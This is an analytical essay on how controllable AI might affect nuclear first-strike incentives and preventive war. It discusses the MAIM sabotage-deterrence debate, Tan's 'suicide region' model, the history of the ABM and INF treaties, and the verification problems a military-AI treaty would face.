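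Control also gives a rival one less reason to attack, because it no longer has to fear that the leader's AI might escape control and harm everyone. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* lists that danger among the reasons China might fear American superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans in every strategically important field. China would still fear American intentions, even if the United States could control its AI.

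### Could the leader reassure its rivals?

Patell and Guest examine how the United States might convince rivals that it would not dominate them. The obvious first step is a public promise, because breaking it would damage the country's reputation. But American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if doing so seemed to benefit the United States. A country made far richer and stronger by AI might also shrug off a penalty that looks large today. A later president may have different aims, or the same president's aims may change once domination becomes possible.

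One proposal is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specification that governs how an AI model behaves. Delaney describes a version in which the AI would refuse to help overthrow a foreign government and would block attempts to build a replacement AI without this rule. Controllable AI is poorly suited to this, because it would drop the rule if its authorised commanders told it to. To offer a real guarantee, those commanders would have to give up some control.

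But reassurance doesn't have to be perfect. As Patell and Guest point out, rivals may doubt that AI can deliver a decisive advantage, that the United States will get one, or that it would use it to trample them. They may also expect to catch up later, in which case American restraint has to last only until then. In the example above, persuading Chinese leaders to lower their estimate of t from 90 to 80 per cent would make waiting the better choice.

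### How likely is a preventive attack?

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, considered three ways that competition over AGI might lead to preventive war. They found that war was unlikely in absolute terms, but more likely to be fought to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The published RAND study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reached the same conclusion.

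In the bargaining model, this difference could come partly from c. A country behind in AI would be attacking an opponent whose nuclear forces are intact, so its c is high. The leader might be able to use AI to destroy many of its rival's weapons and intercept some of the rest, so its c could be much lower. Suppose the leader has a 0.9 chance of winning now but expects only 0.5 once its rival catches up, with d still at 0.9. If c is 0.9, fighting is worth 0 and waiting up to 1. If AI reduces c to 0.3, fighting is worth 6 and waiting at most 2.8. Damage limitation could therefore give the leader a motive for preventive war even if a complete disarming strike remained impossible.

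The RAND study, quoted by Clark (2025) in *Import AI 430*, lists four factors that affect whether a country attacks preventively: the expected shift in power, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. The study finds that attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, particularly if they expect the change to be fast and the first country's lead to last. Clark worries that teaching leaders how powerful AI could become might make them more willing to attack.

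A RAND exercise offers some support for this worry. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage favoured a more aggressive American response, one that would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. This difference of opinion in a discussion exercise is much weaker evidence than leaders' behaviour in a real crisis would be.

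Rendall and colleagues see several reasons to doubt that states would attack a rival. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not stop the rival's programme, and a nuclear power seems unlikely to go to war over work that looks harmless. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. An attack would become more likely if a rival's AI were visibly speeding up its own development. They also expect an AI race to add to tensions over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

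### Deterring a bid for dominance with sabotage

In 2025 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, proposed using the threat of preventive attack to maintain stability. They called the idea mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction. If one state made an aggressive bid for AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project, perhaps starting with cyberattacks and going as far as strikes on data centres. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defends the claim that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned its AI lead into an insurmountable advantage.

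Delaney divides the argument into three claims: China would expect an American monopoly on superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, it would respond with attacks that delay American AI by at least six months, and the United States would then back down. He gives these claims probabilities of 70, 60 and 60 per cent, each assuming that the earlier ones hold, so the probability that all three hold is about 25 per cent. That total is sensitive to small changes in the estimates, rising to 39 per cent if each is ten points higher and falling to 15 per cent if each is ten points lower.

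Critics object that the proposal lacks a clear trigger. Wildeford and Delaney (2025), in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, contrast it with nuclear deterrence, where the red line is a nuclear attack. AI development has no comparable line, so the United States could add computing power in small steps, none of which would seem worth a war. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* says deterrence requires a clearly communicated red line and a credible threat, and concludes that the proposal in its current form does not meet the conditions for stability.

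Delaney also replies to this objection in his own later article. He argues that ambiguity can deter. Russia doesn't know what would make a NATO country shoot down one of its jets, but it would probably be more aggressive if it knew that no NATO country would do so. China could also start with cyberattacks and small acts of sabotage, which would show how seriously it took the matter before either side used missiles.

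A country might also protect its AI well enough to make sabotage fail, by moving data centres underground or spreading training over many sites. Delaney points out that this would be slow and expensive, which might give China time to catch up. It would also undermine MAIM, because sabotage can deter only if data centres remain vulnerable. Delaney suggests that supporters of MAIM should oppose the highest level of cybersecurity for them. Much of RAND's advice conflicts with this. According to Clark, the RAND study on preventive attack recommends dispersed, hardened data centres to make an attack less likely to succeed. If countries relied on MAIM, one that followed RAND's advice could look as if it were preparing to race ahead.

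The larger problem is escalation. Delaney's list of possible attacks ends with nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure and nuclear explosions high above the United States, which would destroy electronics across much of the country. Even conventional missiles fired at data centres could look like a nuclear attack to American warning crews, who might not know where the missiles were headed or what warheads they carried until they landed. MAIM would add a new route to nuclear war, and that route would be most dangerous if leaders already feared for their deterrents.

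*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats to attack. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) also emphasises resilience. It aims to make the United States better able to withstand AI-enabled threats, rather than to win the race or slow it. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller adds that threats of retaliation may not prevent covert sabotage, because the victim may not know who did it; protection works even when the attacker is unknown.

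### The "suicide region"

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that two countries might race to deploy AGI even when each expects to lose by it. In the simplest version of his model, the first country to deploy gets the whole prize, V, and pays a development cost, I. The AI does what its owner intends with probability π. Otherwise it causes damage D to both countries, so their payoffs are

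Leader = πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower = −(1 − π)D

The term for shared damage appears in both lines, so it cancels when a country compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever V exceeds I/π, however large D is. But deployment has a positive expected value only if V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/π. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region".

For example, if I is 10, π is 0.8 and D is 100, a country would rather lead than follow when V is above 12.5, but it expects to gain from deployment only when V is above 37.5. Raising D to 1,000 moves the second threshold to 262.5 and leaves the first unchanged. A worse disaster therefore widens the region between the thresholds, where a country would still rather lead than follow even though it doesn't expect to gain from deployment, and does not discourage the race.

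The region exists only when control is imperfect. If π is 1, both thresholds equal I and the gap between them disappears. With perfectly controllable AI, the countries would still compete for the prize, but they would no longer risk a technical disaster that harms them both.

A similar trap could return if any decisive lead provoked a nuclear war, since both countries would suffer whichever one led. But governments can negotiate with a rival that is threatening war. Tan also assumes that a country that holds back will do nothing while its rival deploys. In his comparison with a nuclear standoff, a country that waits survives, so greater expected damage discourages a first strike. Secure retaliation could keep an AI race closer to that standoff by making it harder for the winner to take everything.

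### The danger of a long, uncertain wait

Kreps thinks the period before AGI arrives is the most dangerous, because states know it may be coming but can't tell how close their rivals are. She compares it with the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union's deep uncertainty about each other contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She therefore thinks faster development could be safer, if governments could follow one another's progress through published test results, the scale of training and energy use. Once AGI existed, it could help leaders predict how a rival would interpret a blockade or a troop movement.

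Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues in the same collection that speed is the danger, because competitors cut corners on safety and security. Reliable control would answer part of this objection, though a rushed developer might still leave its systems open to theft or tampering. Kreps's case also depends on openness that rivals may refuse to provide. She acknowledges that a state could lose out if it reveals its progress while a rival conceals its own. A fast, secret race would shorten the uncertain period but give rivals less time to adjust their forces.

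Her argument applies better to arms build-ups than to preventive war. If China knew that American tracking would never threaten more than half its launchers, it could stop at 60 instead of building 300 to prepare for the worst. But if the United States did have a decisive lead, more information could make an attack more likely. In the domination example, a Chinese leader who put the chance of domination at 50 per cent would wait, but clear evidence of the lead could push that estimate above 83 per cent, the point at which the leader would attack.

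## How the ABM and INF treaties bore on first-strike incentives

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit some weapons even though they could control them. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 restricted defences against long-range missiles. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned a class of land-based missiles, some of which could reach their targets in about ten minutes. Both treaties probably made a first strike less tempting. But money, bargaining and domestic politics did at least as much to bring them about as concern about first strikes, and neither treaty stopped the two sides from making their long-range missiles better at destroying silos.

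### Why a shield can help the side that shoots first

A missile defence increases the incentive to strike first because it is more effective against a weakened retaliation than against a full attack. Suppose the enemy has 1,000 warheads, and a first strike would leave it with 300. The table shows how many would reach the defended country.

| Warheads the defence can stop | Arriving if the enemy strikes first | Arriving if the defended country strikes first | Ratio |
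|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 300 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 900 | 200 | 0.22 |
| 300 | 700 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 | No difference |

If damage is proportional to the number of warheads that arrive, the threshold C1/C2 equals (M − X)/(N − X), where N is the number of warheads before a first strike, M is the number left after it, and X is the number the defence stops. Each extra interceptor lowers the threshold until X reaches M, because stopping one warhead prevents a larger share of the damage when fewer are coming. In reality the first few hundred warheads do most of the harm, so the true thresholds would be higher, but they would still fall as interceptors were added.

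In his RAND memoir, Kent gives a fuller example, using notional forces from the 1980s. Each superpower has a defence that can stop 3,800 warheads. If the Soviet Union strikes first, 1,200 of its 5,000 silo-killing warheads get through. They leave the United States with 800 warheads on land and 3,000 at sea, all of which the Soviet defence can stop. If the United States strikes first, the Soviet defence stops all 1,500 of its silo-killing warheads, and 3,200 of the 7,000 warheads in the Soviet reply get through. So even though the two defences are identical, the Soviet Union can escape missile attack, but only by striking first.

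Kent also calculated his stability index for many combinations of American and Soviet defences. It was fairly high when neither side had any, and when both could stop almost everything. It was high even when only one side had a very strong defence, since that side would be safe and the other devastated whoever fired first. The index fell between these cases, in a "sinkhole" where the American defence could stop about 4,000 to 6,000 warheads and the Soviet one about 2,000 to 5,000. When Kent showed a map of these results to a senior official of the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Ronald Reagan's missile defence programme, the official said, "This is where we want to be," and pointed to a spot near the bottom of the sinkhole.

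Kent and Thaler concluded in 1990 that some level of missile defence might stop accidental launches, unauthorised launches and attacks by smaller nuclear powers without weakening first-strike stability. The first phase of SDI seemed to exceed that level. According to CSIS's *The Evolution of Homeland Missile Defense*, that phase was meant to disrupt a Soviet missile attack, while a later, more modest plan aimed to stop between 10 and 200 warheads. Kent and Thaler also thought that both superpowers would need effective bombers if they ever moved from relying on retaliation to relying on defence, since bombers could still get past a shield built against missiles.

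The safe number of interceptors depends on how large the retaliation would be. One hundred interceptors could stop at most 3 per cent of the 3,800 warheads in Kent's example, but perhaps all of a weakened Chinese retaliation.

### What the ABM Treaty allowed

The United States and the Soviet Union declared in the preamble to the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972) that limiting missile defences would reduce the risk of nuclear war. They promised not to defend their whole territory or build "a base for such a defense". Each could protect two areas, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with up to 100 interceptors in each. The two areas had to be at least 1,300 kilometres apart, according to Russian Life (2008) to stop them growing into a regional shield. The governments cut this to one area each in a 1974 protocol. The Soviet Union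 kept its site at Moscow, and the United States kept one near Grand Forks, North Dakota, which Congress soon closed.

Defending silos fits the stability argument well, because it makes a disarming strike harder without protecting cities from retaliation. Defending the capital is more ambiguous, because it shields millions of people as well as the leaders. But in 1970 Walter Slocombe, a White House aide, argued that a defence site at Washington would give leaders more time to send orders and move to safety, though other officials doubted it.

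Several rules made it hard to expand a permitted defence quickly. The parties could not develop, test or deploy defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on vehicles, or launchers that reloaded rapidly. (The orbiting interceptors in President Trump's 2025 order would have broken this rule. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026) traces the idea to a 1961 Air Force programme.) Any new early-warning radar had to be at the edge of the country and face outwards, because a large radar deep inland could also guide interceptors. Such radars take years to build, so they were the hardest part of a nationwide defence to add quickly.

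Each side could check the other's compliance with satellites and other "national technical means". Both promised not to interfere with those means or hide forbidden work from them, even though photographs of missile bases are useful for targeting as well as counting.

The negotiators also had to decide how to handle defences nobody had invented yet, such as lasers. The Soviet negotiator Aleksandr Shchukin objected that "prohibiting something unknown" would leave it unclear what the treaty covered. The two sides eventually agreed to discuss limits on any new kind of system "based on other physical principles" (Burr 2001, *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972*, a collection of declassified documents with commentary).

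### Why the two governments signed in 1972

In June 1967, at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, lectured the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, on why missile defences were destabilising. The National Security Archive's *Strategic Stability during Middle Cold War* (2021) describes Kosygin as bemused. Kosygin blamed offensive weapons for US-Soviet tension and was shocked that McNamara had talked about them being cheaper than defences. According to the American record (Read 1967, *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State*), President Johnson said that he had held back from authorising full development of a missile defence and that an agreement could prevent a rise in military spending.

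Four years later the Soviet side itself proposed a ban on nationwide defences. The chief American negotiator, Gerard Smith, took this as evidence that Moscow had accepted the theory of mutual deterrence. In 1970, however, CIA analysts had written that the Soviet Union had scaled back its plans for defending Moscow, probably because it recognised that a determined attack would overwhelm the system.

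In May 1969 Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, told Nixon that a ban on missile defences was "probably not in our interest", because it would help the Soviet Union retaliate after an American first strike. He thought the prospect of heavier retaliation might weaken a president's resolve in a crisis. His objection is good evidence both that a ban would reduce the incentive to strike first and that the White House didn't set out to strengthen stability.

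Congress did more to change the American position. In August 1969 the Senate kept funding for Safeguard, Nixon's planned missile defence, only because the vice-president broke a tie. By January 1971 Kissinger's staff feared that Congress might cancel it. They also estimated that, against the worst Soviet threat expected for 1979, only about ten more Minuteman missiles would survive in their silos with four Safeguard sites than with no defence. Kissinger admitted in private that he had "no military rationale" for the sites, but he wanted to keep asking for them because they put pressure on Soviet negotiators.

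In the ABM Treaty, the United States traded away a missile defense system that would have done little and that Congress might not have paid for. When Kissinger defended the treaty to Congress in 1972, he stressed an argument about arms race stability, that the treaty removed a reason to build more offensive missiles. The stability theory shaped what the treaty banned, but cost and poor performance better explain why both governments were willing to sign.

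### The warheads the treaty left alone

An attacker could overwhelm a defence by fitting each missile with MIRVs, several warheads each aimed at a different target. Once the ABM Treaty had limited defences, neither side needed MIRVs to get its retaliation through, but both kept them. Kissinger had argued against a ban, saying the United States would need the extra warheads after a Soviet first strike. An American briefing paper, *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), acknowledged that MIRV was the country's only offensive programme under way. The *Interim Agreement* that accompanied the treaty froze the number of missile launchers, but its fourth article allowed both sides to modernise and replace the missiles.

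Suppose two countries each have 1,000 silo missiles, and destroying a silo takes two warheads. With one warhead per missile, an attacker that fires everything can destroy at most 500 silos and has nothing left. With three warheads per missile, it can attack all 1,000 silos with 667 missiles and keep 333 in reserve. If better guidance lets one warhead destroy a silo, the attacker needs only 334 missiles. The ABM Treaty made it easier for missiles that survived a first strike to reach their targets, but both sides kept improving their ability to destroy missiles on the ground.

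### Ten minutes from West Germany

In 1979 NATO decided to deploy 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 cruise missiles in Western Europe while offering to negotiate. It was responding to the SS-20, a mobile Soviet missile with three warheads that could reach any Western European capital. The first Pershing IIs arrived in West Germany at the end of 1983.

Pershing II had a range, R, of about 1,800 kilometres. If one ignores the atmosphere and the curve of the Earth, a missile on the most efficient path to a target takes

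t = √(2R/g),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. That comes to about ten minutes, a third of the time an intercontinental missile needs. If Soviet forces needed the same seven minutes as American ones to send an order and get their missiles clear, Soviet leaders would have had three minutes for everything else.

Pershing II was also accurate to within a few tens of metres, because its warhead compared a radar picture of the ground below with a stored map. The 108 missiles, with one warhead each, could not have destroyed the Soviet Union's roughly 1,400 silos. But Soviet leaders feared that the missiles could kill them in their command posts before they could order retaliation. American officials replied that Pershing II could not reach Moscow from West Germany. Soviet officials estimated its range at 2,500 kilometres, which would have been enough, and they relied on that estimate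 when judging how much time they would have to respond.

The Soviet government responded by placing shorter-range missiles in East Germany and Czechoslovakia and moving missile submarines nearer the American coast, so both sides now had less warning. The KGB had begun a worldwide search for signs of a surprise attack in 1981, so Pershing II was not the only cause of Soviet fears of one, but it tied those fears to a specific weapon and deadline.

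### What the INF Treaty removed

The United States and the Soviet Union wrote in the INF Treaty that they were "guided by the objective of strengthening strategic stability" (Reagan Library, 1987). They agreed to eliminate all their ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres, whether nuclear or conventional. These included the Pershing II, the SS-20 and the missiles the Soviet Union had sent to East Germany and Czechoslovakia. The treaty did not cover missiles on ships, submarines or aircraft.

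Under the INF treaty, the Soviet Union gave up 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, according to Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*. The last of 654 SS-20s was eliminated in May 1991, according to Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (2019). Crews burned or blew up the missile stages and cut the launchers in two. But each country could first remove the nuclear device and the guidance system, so the treaty removed a fast way of delivering warheads without requiring either country to destroy a warhead.

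Satellites could not fully verify compliance with the INF Treaty, because a shed could hide a mobile missile, so inspectors counted missiles at bases and watched their destruction. Each side could also make 20 short-notice inspections a year for three years, 15 a year for the next five and ten a year for the last five, a total of 185. American inspectors could monitor the gates of the missile factory at Votkinsk around the clock, because it assembled a permitted long-range missile with a stage similar to one in the banned SS-20. Soviet inspectors had the same right at a plant in Magna, Utah.

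A temporary rule in the INF treaty covered long-range mobile launchers, which the treaty did not ban. Six times a year, the United States could name a Soviet base, and crews there had six hours to open the garage roofs and display the missiles on their launchers. They could close the roofs 12 hours after the request. The United States could thus count the launchers at one base by satellite without learning where they would be hidden in a crisis.

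### Other explanations for the INF Treaty

The Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media connects Mikhail Gorbachev's military cuts to the failing Soviet economy. Cost explains his later unilateral cuts to Soviet forces better than it explains the INF treaty, since the Soviet Union had already paid for its SS-20 missiles and destroying them saved little.

For the United States, the treaty was largely about its allies, because the SS-20 could not reach most American territory. NATO had wanted American missiles in Europe partly to reassure Western Europeans that an attack on them would bring the United States into a nuclear war, and in 1987 some European officials worried about losing that reassurance. West German Chancellor Helmut Kohl removed one of the last obstacles to the treaty by promising to dismantle his country's own shorter-range Pershing missiles.

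Public protest is a weaker explanation. More than a million people demonstrated in Western Europe in the autumn of 1983, and NATO deployed the missiles anyway. The two sides reached agreement four years later, when the marches were much smaller. Protest may have encouraged NATO to offer talks, and it probably made it harder for governments to refuse a good offer.

Bargaining power explains much of why the Soviet Union agreed to the INF Treaty. When Reagan proposed eliminating intermediate-range missiles in 1981, the Soviet Union had hundreds and the United States had none in place. Moscow had no reason to accept until the Pershing IIs arrived. Even then, Soviet leaders wanted to link a deal to limits on SDI. *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (1987), an American account of the talks, records that in February 1987 they announced they would accept a separate agreement.

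Both sides could also do without the missiles banned by the INF treaty, because Soviet intercontinental missiles could still hit Western Europe and American submarines could still hit the Soviet Union. From 1990 the United States deployed Trident II, a submarine missile accurate enough to attack silos and able to arrive nearly as fast as a Pershing II if the submarine came close. The treaty therefore reduced the danger of a sudden strike on Soviet leaders without removing it. Concern for stability explains Moscow's eagerness to be rid of Pershing II well, but it is a weaker explanation for anything Washington wanted.

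### How the treaties ended

The first serious challenge to the ABM Treaty came in the 1980s, when American lawyers offered a "broad interpretation" of its wording under which the United States could test space-based defences for SDI. The Soviet side insisted that research stay in the laboratory. Nazarkin (2021) points out in *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty* that the two countries had swapped positions since the 1960s. The Clinton administration returned to the narrow reading.

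George W. Bush chose to leave the ABM Treaty instead. He wanted a defence against missiles from countries such as North Korea and Iraq, and his advisers said openly that the treaty stood in the way. Bush gave notice on 13 December 2001, and the withdrawal took effect six months later, according to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*. Vladimir Putin called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russian security.

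The American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty did not immediately start an arms race. The United States and Russia had just signed a treaty to cut their deployed long-range warheads by about two-thirds. But the day after the withdrawal, Russia abandoned START II, an agreement that would have banned multiple warheads on land-based intercontinental missiles. The withdrawal therefore helped to end the best attempt to deal with the problem the negotiators of 1972 had left open, though START II had never entered into force and might have failed anyway. Almost 20 years after the withdrawal, the Deep Cuts Commission's *Missile Defense and the Offense-Defense Relationship* judged that missile defence was destabilising even though it still did not work against the major powers' forces. It suggested that worry about future American defences might partly explain China's new silos.

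The INF Treaty ended in a dispute over cheating. Inspections had stopped on 31 May 2001, as the treaty provided, according to the State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001). In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, later identified as the 9M729. The treaty allowed long-range tests from a fixed launcher if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. In 2018 Dan Coats, then the US director of national intelligence, said he believed Russia had tested the 9M729 to well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher and to less than 500 from a mobile one, so each test looked legal on its own.

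Russia said that the missile's range was 480 kilometres and displayed its launch canister in January 2019. American officials did not attend because a display could not prove how far the missile could fly. Russia's main complaint against the United States was about an American missile defence site in Romania, whose launchers resembled those that fire cruise missiles from ships. The United States replied that the land version lacked the software and equipment to fire cruise missiles.

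The United States withdrew from the INF treaty on 2 August 2019. It blamed Russia's 9M729 missile, but it also wanted missiles to match China's, since China had never joined the treaty and most of its land-based missiles were in the banned range. Sixteen days later, the American military fired a cruise missile from a ground-based launcher of the type Russia had complained about. In 2024 it took a new launcher for such missiles to the Philippines. That November, Russia hit Dnipro, Ukraine, with the Oreshnik, an intermediate-range ballistic missile, and in August 2025 it dropped a promise not to deploy such weapons first. The war in Ukraine and the rivalry over Taiwan might have led to some of these deployments even if the treaty had remained in force, but the deployments would have violated it.

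### Counting, cheating and parity

Both treaties limited large objects that inspectors or satellites could count. A complete ban was easier to check than a ceiling, because a single SS-20 found after the deadline would have been a violation, while checking a ceiling of 100 missiles requires accounting for all of them.

The most important violation disputes under the two treaties went differently because one violation was much easier to see. In 1983 American satellites found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, far from the border and facing across Soviet territory. The Soviet Union claimed for years that the radar was for tracking spacecraft, then admitted in 1989 that it broke the ABM Treaty and agreed to dismantle it. The radar never went into service. The INF dispute over Russia's 9M729 missile was about its range, which depends on fuel, engine and flight programme,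 none of which satellites can see. The dispute over the launchers in Romania was partly about software, and disputes over a limit on military AI might be about software from the start.

Rough equality mattered as well. In March 1971 American negotiators proposed that the United States have four defended sites and the Soviet Union one. The Soviet delegation thought this absurd, and the ABM Treaty became possible only when both sides accepted the same limits. The INF Treaty also set equal limits, although the Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States to meet them. By 2019 equality between Washington and Moscow was no longer enough, because China was free to build the missiles both had given up.

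Peters (2026) argues in *Strategic Stability in a Three-Nuclear-Peer World* that mutual vulnerability can't work among three nuclear peers, since any two could combine to gain first-strike superiority over the third. He concludes that the United States should build more offensive weapons and defences. A second attacker would bring more warheads to aim at American silos, but would add much less to the search for American submarines. Three-way rivalry makes it harder to agree on numerical limits, but a missile shield would still be most useful to whichever country struck first.

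## Is a binding treaty on military AI justified by stability alone?

Much of the AI that might threaten nuclear forces is software running on ordinary computers, so satellites and inspectors cannot count it as they counted missiles under the ABM and INF treaties.

Concern for stability does justify binding limits on some of the hardware that AI would make more useful in a first strike, especially missile interceptors. It is a much weaker argument for a treaty on military AI itself. There are other reasons to want such a treaty, such as protecting civilians or keeping AI from escaping human control, but they are separate from the argument here, which has five premises:

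1. Controllable AI gives states more reason to strike first or to build up their forces.
2. States can't remove that pressure by acting alone.
3. Some limit on weapons or AI would reduce it.
4. Rivals could check that each was keeping to the limit.
5. A binding rule would work better than a pledge.

### Could states solve the problem alone?

One objection to the first premise is that AI may do more to help forces hide than to help others find them. Stefanick expects this for submarines, and launcher crews can still escape tracking with little effort. But governments arm in response to forecasts, and a one-in-five chance that tracking will work well might lead China to build hundreds of launchers it would never need.

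In ChinaTalk's interview *Nukes and AI*, two former US officials who worked on nuclear policy, Pranay Vaddi and Chris McGuire, disagree about how long US submarines can stay hidden. McGuire thinks the United States can't count on hiding them even for the next five to ten years. Vaddi doesn't think the oceans are close to becoming transparent, but he says that even a 10 per cent increase in risk might change how the United States deploys its forces.

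The first premise is therefore plausible even if the tracking never works. But if the pressure comes mostly from fear, a treaty can relieve it only by changing what governments believe about each other, which depends on verification.

The second premise is weaker, because a country can do a lot to protect its own forces. Suppose China keeps a third of its missile submarines on patrol, and American forces have an even chance of keeping track of each one. If China has six submarines, two are at sea, and the Americans have a 25 per cent chance of tracking both. If it has 12, four are at sea, and the chance of tracking them all falls to about 6 per cent. China can also add decoys and tunnels without another country's agreement, while a treaty might take years to negotiate.

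A treaty could even reduce stability, because inspectors who had to count launchers would need to learn which were real and which were decoys.

In "The Standstill Conundrum" (2021), Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American team that negotiated New START, considered how the United States should respond if better sensors and data analysis made second-strike forces vulnerable. She looked at both negotiated measures and changes to the forces themselves.

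The best reason to negotiate is that a frightened government may choose something more dangerous than decoys. Goldstein and Salib describe a launch system that would fire unless someone sent it a coded message at regular intervals. They also suggest that a weak state could threaten to set off a hidden nuclear stockpile on its own territory, which missile defences could not prevent. Enough explosions might cause a nuclear winter, a climate collapse that would harm every country.

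Large, rich countries can probably protect their forces without resorting to anything like this. But they can't control how a rival interprets 240 new launchers. A country as small as North Korea may not have an option that is both cheap and safe.

### What each limit would do

The third premise depends on which limit a treaty would contain. The table compares six candidates.

| Limit | What it would restrict | How a breach would show | Incentive it would lower |
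|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of launch | Letting software decide to fire nuclear weapons | Probably only through a leak or a launch | Firing early for fear of the enemy's automated systems |
| Non-interference with command networks | Hacking or attacking warning systems and launch communications | The victim finds malware or loses a satellite | Firing before losing the ability to send orders |
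| Submarine sanctuaries | Hunting missile submarines in agreed waters | The owner's sonar detects an intruder | Firing submarine missiles before losing them |
| Caps on interceptors | The number and location of missile defences | Satellites see new silos and radars, and trackers see new interceptors in orbit | Striking first and stopping the weakened retaliation |
| Caps on tracking systems | The number or use of satellites and other sensors | Extra satellites are visible, but data analysis is not | Striking first, or dispersing launchers early |
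| Hardware guarantees | What AI chips may be used for | Chips go missing or stop producing valid records | Depends on the rule the chips enforce |

Requiring human control of launch, the limit governments discuss most, would do little about the incentives examined here. If AI reliably obeys its commanders, they already control it. Vaddi describes how a president might approve a single option to destroy China's nuclear forces, after which autonomous weapons already in the region would find and hit their targets. The United States would have kept its promise of human control, because a human made the decision, but Chinese launchers would be no safer.

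The promise of human control also leaves plenty of room for AI elsewhere in nuclear operations. McGuire says AI has to be used throughout the command network, and he expects it to help with early warning there. According to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), the commander of US nuclear forces said in March that AI was now "integral" to the command's mission. A human-control rule could still discourage worried states from automating their launches. Russia may have the strongest reason to refuse such a rule. McGuire says it has an automated system because it doesn't trust its people to carry out a launch order.

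A ban on interfering with command networks would address a more relevant fear, that an attacker could prevent retaliation by cutting off the order to fire. Under a 1971 agreement with no end date, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to tell each other at once about signs of interference with their missile warning systems, if it could create a risk of nuclear war. A new treaty could go further and forbid the interference itself.

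Intelligence agencies would object to a ban, because the access they need to read a rival's messages is often the same access they would need to block them. A victim that finds malware may not be able to tell whether it was meant for reading messages or blocking them. A ban could cover both, but only if governments were willing to give up the intelligence.

The owner of a submarine sanctuary could detect violations with its own sensors. Suppose the sanctuary is a circle 1,000 kilometres across. At the 10 kilometres an hour that Stefanick assumes, an attack submarine would take about two days to reach the centre and more than five months to sweep the whole area once. Attack submarines would probably have to enter well before a first strike, which would give the owner some warning.

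But the obvious place for a Chinese sanctuary is the South China Sea, where busy shipping lanes cross waters that several countries claim. Staying out could look like accepting China's claims. In a war over Taiwan, the US Navy would also want to hunt Chinese attack submarines there.

A cap on interceptors would do more to reduce the benefit of striking first. Suppose 20 Chinese warheads survive an American attack and arrive without decoys. If each interceptor has the 55 per cent chance of success that Pimpale gives, the present 44 would let about four warheads through. Two hundred interceptors would have a 99 per cent chance of stopping all 20. The United States would need years to build the extra 156, and China could see them being built.

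Washington would object that it needs interceptors against North Korea. The cap could allow for that, but it would be hard to find a number high enough to defend against North Korea and low enough to reassure China. This would be easier if China had more survivable warheads, because a small defence would then matter less.

Interceptor caps are also the candidate least related to AI. AI makes them more important, since better tracking would leave fewer warheads for the interceptors to stop, but inspectors wouldn't have to examine any software. The stability argument therefore mostly supports limits on hardware. A treaty that limited AI itself would have to regulate how states analyse their data.

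### What inspectors would have to see

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain the main obstacle to arms control in "Why Arms Control Is So Rare" (2020). An agreement needs enough inspection to catch cheating, but what inspectors learn may also help their government plan an attack. If any inspection thorough enough to catch cheating would reveal more than a state can safely show, the two sides will not reach an agreement, even if both would be better off with one. Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, the great-power arms races between the world wars, and the Cold War.

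Inspectors can sometimes verify compliance without learning much else about a weapon. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives an example from the INF Treaty. Inspectors had to distinguish the banned SS-20 from the SS-25, a permitted missile that looked the same from outside. The SS-20 had three warheads and the SS-25 had one, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off, which revealed little else about the missile.

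Nobody has an equivalent instrument for AI. Fujimoto and Benz write that there is no way to verify whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation, and that methods for working out what happens inside a neural network are too immature to convince every expert. Even a perfect instrument wouldn't be enough. A model that can recognise a lorry can usually recognise a missile launcher, so a treaty would have to restrict how the owner uses the model.

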